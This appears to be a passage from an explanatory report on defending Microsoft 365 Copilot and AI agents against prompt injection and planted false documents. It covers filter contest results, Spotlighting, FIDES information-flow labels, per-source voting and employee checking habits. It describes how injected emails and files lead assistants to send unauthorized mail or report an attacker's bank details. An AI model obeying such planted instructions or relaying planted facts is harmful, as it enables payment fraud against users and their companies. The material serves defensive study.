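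About 19% of the emails that the defenses detected would have triggered the sending tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. Attackers seem to have had to weaken their instructions to disguise them, which is a good reason to keep even an imperfect filter.

The organizers strengthened all the defenses for the second round, and no attempt got past the full combination protecting GPT-4o-mini. This was the contest's best result for layered defenses, but it came from the two simpler levels, in which the assistant summarized recent emails without searching for a topic. Because the organizers changed several defenses at once, the result doesn't show which change mattered.

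Newer models resisted the old attacks better, but not completely. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them, the attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The researchers also had a model write 500 new attacks based on the successful techniques. Of these, 18% worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. Nobody refined the new attacks after seeing them fail, so a determined attacker should do better.

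The contest measured whether attackers could make the assistant send unauthorized emails, and didn't test whether they could make it give false answers. Causing a false answer could be easier, since the attacker doesn't have to get the assistant to use a tool with exactly the right address and content. Contestants also all needed some form of instruction, because they had to make the assistant take an action. The contest is therefore evidence about the bank-details email and Eve's override, but not about her plain false figures, which contain no instructions.

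### Marking text that came from outside

Spotlighting is meant to help the model tell the user's request from retrieved text. In its simplest form, the application puts a random marker before and after the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey anything in between. In other forms, it inserts a special character between all the words or converts the whole text into a code that the model can read. Microsoft says Spotlighting is one of the techniques it uses internally, but doesn't say which form protects which Copilot feature.

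A random marker should help against the bank-details email, which relied on imitating Copilot's source labels. An attacker can't copy a marker that the application generates anew for each request. The email's instruction to rely only on that email would also be inside the marked text, where the model has been told not to follow instructions.

On that level of the contest, 53% of the teams still got the model to disobey. With a smaller model, Phi-3, almost every attack on longer collections of emails failed once Spotlighting was on. But Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't process the complicated formatting, in which case it may have become useless for ordinary requests too.

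Marking doesn't make a false statement less believable. Copilot is supposed to take facts from the marked text, and the attacker's account number would look like a fact. If Spotlighting worked perfectly, Copilot would treat the email as one source among several and might report two account numbers. That would be much better for the victim than one false number beside a genuine citation, but Copilot can report both only if its search also finds the genuine record.

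Telling the model to ignore every instruction in a document can also make it ignore instructions the user wants it to follow. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of last season's sales report based on a retrieved tutorial on how to summarize such reports. A company's reporting guide might require listing regions by revenue and leaving out returns, and an assistant that ignored it would produce the wrong report.

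This is a good objection to a blanket ban, though it doesn't show that an assistant must obey every file. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a defense should consider whom an instruction addresses, whether it fits the current task, and whether the user asked for the resulting action. By that test, Copilot could follow the guide's rule about the order of regions and ignore a sentence in Eve's sales report that forbids using other reports.

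The test gets harder when the attacker can edit the guide. An instruction to take all Whoville figures from Eve's report would then fit the task and come from a document the user chose. Choosing a document is also weak evidence that the user approves of everything in it. In the second step of Måløy's Word attack, for example, the attached file looked like an ordinary internal report but contained hidden instructions.

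### Mail filters and limits on access

Mail filtering can stop an attack before Copilot searches the mailbox. The Hacker News reports that Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email security product, inspects incoming mail. It would therefore inspect the bank-details email, and blocking that email would protect every Copilot feature, including any without its own classifier. The article gives no detection rate, and neither Microsoft nor Måløy has said whether Defender would recognize the instructions from the Word attack.

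A filter that looks for malicious links and attachments would probably miss an email that contains only text about a bank account. Microsoft's newer option to keep external email out of Copilot's answers avoids this weakness because it doesn't need to recognize the attack. Neither measure applies to Eve's report, which she saves directly to the company drive.

Microsoft's guide to preparing SharePoint for Copilot lists reviews of who can access each site, policies on site ownership and controls on oversharing. These measures can remove files that Bob never needed to see, including forgotten drafts with outdated figures. But a review would leave Eve's permissions in place, because she has a legitimate reason to write about jackets and share reports with Bob.

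In the Texas experiment, the attacks took longer when the attacker could open only half of the 500 genuine files, but they still worked. Planting a false figure requires permission to write and share a file, which most employees need to do their jobs.

Restricting which sites Copilot searches has a similar problem. If Eve's report is on the same site as Alice's, hiding the site hides both reports. A company could instead publish approved figures on a site where only Alice can add files, and hide the other sales sites. Copilot would then normally not find Eve's report, unless Bob had recently opened it. The bank-details email is in a mailbox, so restrictions on SharePoint sites don't affect it.

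Sensitivity labels, which mark how confidential a file is, could work in the attacker's favor. An organization can set a policy that stops Copilot from summarizing files and emails with certain labels, but Microsoft says Copilot can still show a link to them. If a company protects its supplier records this way and the attacker's email has no such label, Copilot could take the account number from the email and show a link to the genuine record beside it. Zenity's attack needed careful instructions to produce that combination. The supplier example is an inference from the documented behavior, so a company with such a policy would need to test whether it happens.

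A policy that doesn't depend on the model's judgment can still fail if software applies it incorrectly. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed a bug, first identified on January 21, 2026, that let Copilot Chat summarize confidential emails despite labels and active data loss prevention (DLP) policies.

### Labels that carry trust through the system

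Confidentiality labels govern who may read a file. To deal with false sources, a system must also track who could have written the information. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and copying them to everything the system derives from it. Security engineers have used it in other software for decades.

The simplest integrity labels, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) defines them, are "trusted" and "untrusted". Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data becomes untrusted. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data, and a combined result takes the union of the lists. If Copilot used both sales reports, its answer would have the label

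{Alice} ∪ {Eve} = {Alice, Eve}

A rule that only Alice may supply sales figures would reject this answer without any need to detect that Eve's figures are false. The rule works equally well with or without a planted instruction.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES on this principle at Microsoft. It protects AI agents, which are assistants that can use tools to send messages, make payments or change files. Suppose a user asks such an agent to find a supplier's bank details and pay an invoice:

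1. The agent searches the mailbox, and FIDES labels the attacker's email as untrusted.
2. FIDES stores the email under a variable name. The model that plans the work receives only the name, so it can't follow instructions in the text.
3. A separate model without access to any tools reads the email and extracts the account number, which FIDES also labels as untrusted.
4. The planning model requests the payment. Before the payment tool runs, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. If the policy requires a trusted account number, FIDES blocks the payment.

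The planning model can also send the separate model a question that can be answered only with yes or no, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The answer still comes from untrusted text, but an attacker can hardly pass on instructions through a single yes or no.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo, which simulates attacks on an agent doing office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. After correcting the automatic scoring by hand, they counted 152 successful attacks on a basic agent and 21 on FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded. Unlike a filter's detection rate, this result doesn't depend on whether the model recognizes an attack, but it covers only actions that the policy forbids and data that is correctly labeled.

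The protection made the agent less useful. This table gives the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Tasks | Basic agent without checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The simple average over the four groups falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. FIDES did better with o1, a model trained for reasoning, because o1 handled the variables more reliably, so the drop may be smaller with current models. Some failures were intentional. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment, and the policy blocked them because the file was untrusted. These tasks are a practical example of the reporting-guide objection.

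FIDES's guarantee is much weaker for false answers. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential and check the policy only before the agent uses a tool. If the employee asks for the account number and makes the payment personally, FIDES lets the attacker's number through. The separate model can also follow planted instructions while reading. In the researchers' example, an email makes it return an empty summary. When they corrected the scores, they didn't count attacks that changed text without changing the agent's actions or leaking data, so a corrupted Copilot answer would not have counted.

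Their design does allow a policy check before the reply. A company could require that answers about supplier accounts come only from records its accounts department wrote. That seems manageable for a few high-risk subjects, but someone would have to decide who may supply which facts. Trusting all internal files would be simpler, but it would stop only the outsider's email and let Eve's report through. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes that label files from private code repositories "trusted", which also relies on insiders being trustworthy.

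Labels could also help when a report passes on a false figure. If Copilot wrote Bob's memo from Eve's report, it could add Eve's name to the memo's label, and Copilot's answer to Carol the next day would still carry that name. But if Bob typed the figure in himself, the system would record only Bob as the source.

Microsoft has built the method into some products for developers, but its announcements do not list Microsoft 365 Copilot among them. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced FIDES as an experimental option in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. A data source that a developer forgets to label is trusted by default. The post recommends skipping FIDES when an agent has no powerful tools and "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". The article on prototypes also reports experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI,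 a separate programming assistant, and in selected tools that connect agents to Work IQ. These tools could eventually protect actions that agents take with company email and files, but the same checks would not then apply to Copilot's answers to employees.

### Answering from each source separately

Because Copilot adds everything it retrieves to a single prompt, an instruction in one document can change how the model uses all the others. Another design gives the model one retrieved passage at a time, collects an answer from each, and combines the answers, for example by majority vote. Eve's override could still corrupt the answer from her own report, but the model would never read that report together with Alice's.

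This should also weaken a false text that says the true figure is outdated. When the model reads that text alone, it has no competing passage to reject, and the text counts as one vote like any other.

The vote protects the answer only if enough passages are honest. If *n* passages give the correct answer and *p* planted passages agree on a false one, the correct answer wins when

*n* > *p*

Suppose the search returns five passages for Bob's question. Alice's report, a slide deck and an email give the true figure, Eve's report gives the false one, and the washing instructions give none. The vote is three to one for the true figure. If Eve adds two more files that displace the slide deck and the washing instructions, the false figure wins three to two. A system that retrieves five passages can therefore tolerate at most two planted ones, and only if the other three all contain the right answer.

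In this calculation, "honest" has to mean correct, because Bob's memo would count as a vote for Eve's figure even though he repeats it in good faith. A system could stop Eve from winning with copies under her own name by giving each author one vote, but Bob's memo would still add a second vote for her figure.

Supplier bank details are the hardest case for this method. The company may have only one genuine record, so one email from the attacker ties the vote and a second wins it. In a tie, the system could show both account numbers and their sources instead of choosing one. Answering from each passage separately also takes more computing, since five passages require five calls to the model, and it works poorly for questions that no single document can answer. If Bob asks how sales changed between two quarters and each quarter has its own report, neither report contains the answer.

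## Whether employees check the answers and sources they are given

A false answer that gets past the filters does harm only if someone acts on it. Microsoft expects employees to review the sources first. Many employees admit they skip that step at least sometimes, and in one experiment with a chatbot, participants looked at the links for only one in ten answers that cited sources. Nobody appears to have published how often Copilot users open citations.

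### What employees report

In a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 66% reported relying on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% reported making mistakes at work because of AI, according to KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

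The 66% is a share of people, not of answers. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025) gives 57% for Australia and words the item as "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy", which could describe a daily habit or a single lapse. On a related question in their full report, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 49% of employees had at least sometimes relied on AI to do a task instead of learning to do it themselves, and another 23% had done so rarely. That result could be reported as either 49% or 72%, depending on whether "rarely" is counted.

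Among employees with AI training, 63% reported complacent or inappropriate use of AI, compared with 46% of those without training. But trained employees were also more likely to say they engaged critically with AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%). Employees who trusted AI more tended to scrutinize it less. These findings are correlations in self-reported data about AI tools in general.

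Two UK government departments asked about Copilot itself. For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff filled in 300 diaries covering 1,424 uses in late 2024. For each use, they recorded whether they had checked the output and how long that took compared with doing the task without Copilot. Checking an email took less time with Copilot in 51% of cases, while checking slides took more time in 30%. The published chart combines "did not check" with "not comparable", so it gives no separate figure for unchecked answers. For data analysis, the combined share was 15%.

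Another diary question was whether staff had ever encountered false or misleading information presented as fact. In response, 22% said they had, 43% said they had not, and most of the others were unsure or didn't answer. The answers reflect only the errors people noticed, so someone who believed a planted sales figure would have answered no.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) draws on 1,716 survey responses and 19 interviews. The interviewees described reviewing and editing Copilot's output as a professional duty. They were more confident when Copilot used internal or familiar material, and checked answers from the web more closely.

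That habit is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but it helps an attacker. Eve's report and Jane's announcement were both internal files, and the email with the bank details was in the victim's own mailbox. The interviewees were often confident because they already knew the material, as when Copilot summarized a meeting they had attended, but someone who asks for a supplier's account number usually doesn't know it and so can't check the answer from memory.

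Employees can also review an answer without verifying it. When the Department for Business and Trade asked staff what they had changed in Copilot's output, many described correcting grammar, tone and American spellings, and several had corrected inaccurate information. Some interviewees said they checked less thoroughly when they weren't going to share the output.

### What participants did with citations

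Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded what people did instead of asking them about it. In March 2024 they invited 303 people to ask ten questions each on a website that passed the questions to ChatGPT. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, and others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

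Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. They checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), where checking meant holding the mouse over a link to see its web address. They probably opened the linked pages even less often. Of the participants who saw citations, 42% checked at least one.

According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the detailed results support this less clearly. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. When they had looked at the random links, their trust scores averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who checked a link also tended to trust the answer less, but the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the link from the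 doubt that may have prompted them to look.

The results for relevant links may apply to Copilot better than those for random links. Ding and colleagues found the relevant links by searching Google for ChatGPT's finished answer, so the pages had played no part in producing it. Similarly, the bank-details attack cited a genuine document on the right subject that hadn't supplied the account number. The experiment suggests that such a link makes an answer more believable. It doesn't show whether readers would notice a contradiction, because the researchers didn't plant false answers.

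Participants also chose their own questions, were paid two dollars, and had nothing at stake in the answers. An employee about to send money has more reason to check, so the 9.8% isn't an estimate for employees making payments.

The Department for Business and Trade observed some staff at work but scored their finished work, not their use of citations. In a spreadsheet exercise, three Copilot users averaged 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while three colleagues without Copilot averaged 2.7. When summarizing reports, the Copilot users scored 4 and the others 2.5. The groups are too small to generalize from, but the Copilot users in the spreadsheet exercise handed in inaccurate work even with an observer present.

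### Opening, comparing and confirming

"Check the source" can mean three things. An employee can open the cited file, compare the file with the answer, or confirm the fact through a channel that doesn't depend on either. The three main false answers would fare differently:

| False answer | Open the cited file | Compare it with the answer | Confirm independently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement of a new CEO | May raise doubts, since it is a colleague's Word file | Finds no problem, because the file supports the answer | Exposes it, for example on Microsoft's own news page |
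| Sales figures without a citation | Impossible, though the missing link is a warning | Impossible until Bob finds a report himself | Exposes them, if Bob asks Alice or looks in the sales records |
| Bank details with a misdirected citation | Reassures the victim, because the file is genuine | Exposes the mismatch | Exposes the false account |

Only confirmation from an independent source works in all three cases. Carol received Eve's false figure through Bob's memo. She could open the memo, find the figure and phone Bob, who would confirm it in good faith, but all these checks rely on Eve's report. For independent confirmation, Carol would have to ask Alice or look at the sales records. Asking Copilot again in different words has the same weakness as calling Bob, because Copilot may retrieve the same memo.

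### Paying a supplier

Suppose an employee owes TechCorp Solutions $40,000 and asks Copilot where to send it. Copilot gives the attacker's account number and cites the company's genuine supplier record.

1. The employee opens the record. It is real, and a colleague wrote it. If he stops here, he pays the criminal.
2. He compares the two account numbers and finds that they differ. He now knows that something is wrong, but not which number is right. Suppliers do change banks, and the record could be out of date.
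3. He phones TechCorp on a number that the company had on file before this payment came up, and asks for the account number. TechCorp reads out the one in the record, and he pays that account.

An employee who calls a supplier to check an account number needs a phone number from somewhere other than Copilot's answer or a recent email, because an attacker who can plant an account number can also plant a phone number. Asking the supplier to read out the account number is also safer than reading it to them, since a busy person may agree without listening closely.

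Calling the supplier's phone number on file works equally well whether the employee got the account number from Copilot or directly from a fraudulent email, because the call checks the account number itself. It can fail if a criminal has already changed the phone number on file or has an accomplice at the supplier.

Companies need this rule with or without Copilot. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a supplier or an executive, or take over a real mailbox, to get a company to send them money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about it and $3 billion in losses, second only to losses from investment fraud. The 2024 figures were 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion, according to *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a summary by the law firm Adams and Reese.

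None of these totals measures fraud through Copilot. The security vendor Fortra's *AI and Cryptocurrency Scams Are Costing Americans Billions, FBI Reports* relays that businesses attributed just over $30 million of the 2025 losses, about 1% of the total, to scams with a confirmed AI element. That figure covers any use of AI, such as impersonating an executive. The true share could be higher because victims may not know that AI was involved.

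### What checking costs

Employees use Copilot to save time, but checking its answers takes up some of the time saved. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users in a trial with 20,000 licenses estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions compared users with non-users and estimated a saving of 19 minutes, though it also relied on what staff reported. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* reports that time spent verifying and editing Copilot's output offset some of the savings in Australia's government trial.

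The table uses a hypothetical employee to show how much the choice of rule matters. She asks Copilot for eight facts a day. Looking up a fact in the cited file or the company's records takes her two minutes, and a phone call takes ten. Two of the eight facts go into reports that other people will use, and twice a week she pays a new or changed bank account. The table starts from the lower estimate of 19 minutes saved and counts only extra checks, because users may already have allowed for their usual checking in that estimate.

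| Rule | Extra minutes a day | Minutes still saved | What gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra checks | 0 | 19 | Any false answer she doesn't happen to notice |
| Compare a random one in ten with its source | 1.6 | 17.4 | At least nine in ten one-off false answers |
| Compare every answer with its source | 16 | 3 | False files that support the answer, like Jane's |
| Phone someone about every answer | 80 | None (61 lost) | Very little |
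| Phone about new or changed accounts, and look up reported figures in the original records | 8 | 11 | False answers that she neither pays on nor reports |

Comparing every answer uses up most of the time saved and still misses Jane's file. Random checks take little time and could reveal that Copilot often gets a subject wrong, but they are a poor defense against an attacker who needs only one false answer at the right moment. The last rule takes half as much time as comparing everything and requires independent checks where a mistake would do serious harm.

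These results depend on how much people use Copilot. At the Department for Business and Trade, the average license holder took 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. If each check took two minutes, checking them all would take just over two minutes a day. But a single action can produce a long report with dozens of figures, any of which could mislead a reader if false.

For payments, the case for a call is strong even if fraud is rare. The FBI's 2025 figures work out to about $120,000 lost per complaint. If an employee's time costs $60 an hour, a ten-minute call costs $10. It pays for itself if it prevents one loss of that size in every 12,000 calls:

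$120,000 / $10 = 12,000

Losses vary widely around the average, and a company that makes only small payments has less to lose. But even with an average loss of $5,000, the calls would break even if one in 500 stopped a fraud. A company that calls only about new and changed accounts doesn't have to repeat the call for suppliers whose details it has already confirmed.

The weakness of a rule based on cost is that people don't always know what an answer will lead to when they ask for it. Bob might ask about fleece jackets out of curiosity, keep the figure in his notes, and use it a month later in a proposal to close the Whoville region. Employees should therefore check an answer before they pay, publish or sign anything based on it, or save a figure from it in a shared document, rather than when Copilot gives it. Checking before saving would also have kept Eve's figure out of the memo that misled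 Carol.

The person who approves the payment or the proposal can't be expected to know which parts came from Copilot. In the Australian trial, the Digital Transformation Agency found that 61% of managers surveyed could not confidently identify Copilot's output. A manager applying a rule only to "AI-generated" figures would therefore miss many of them. Requiring a call for every new or changed bank account avoids that problem, because nobody has to work out where the account number came from.
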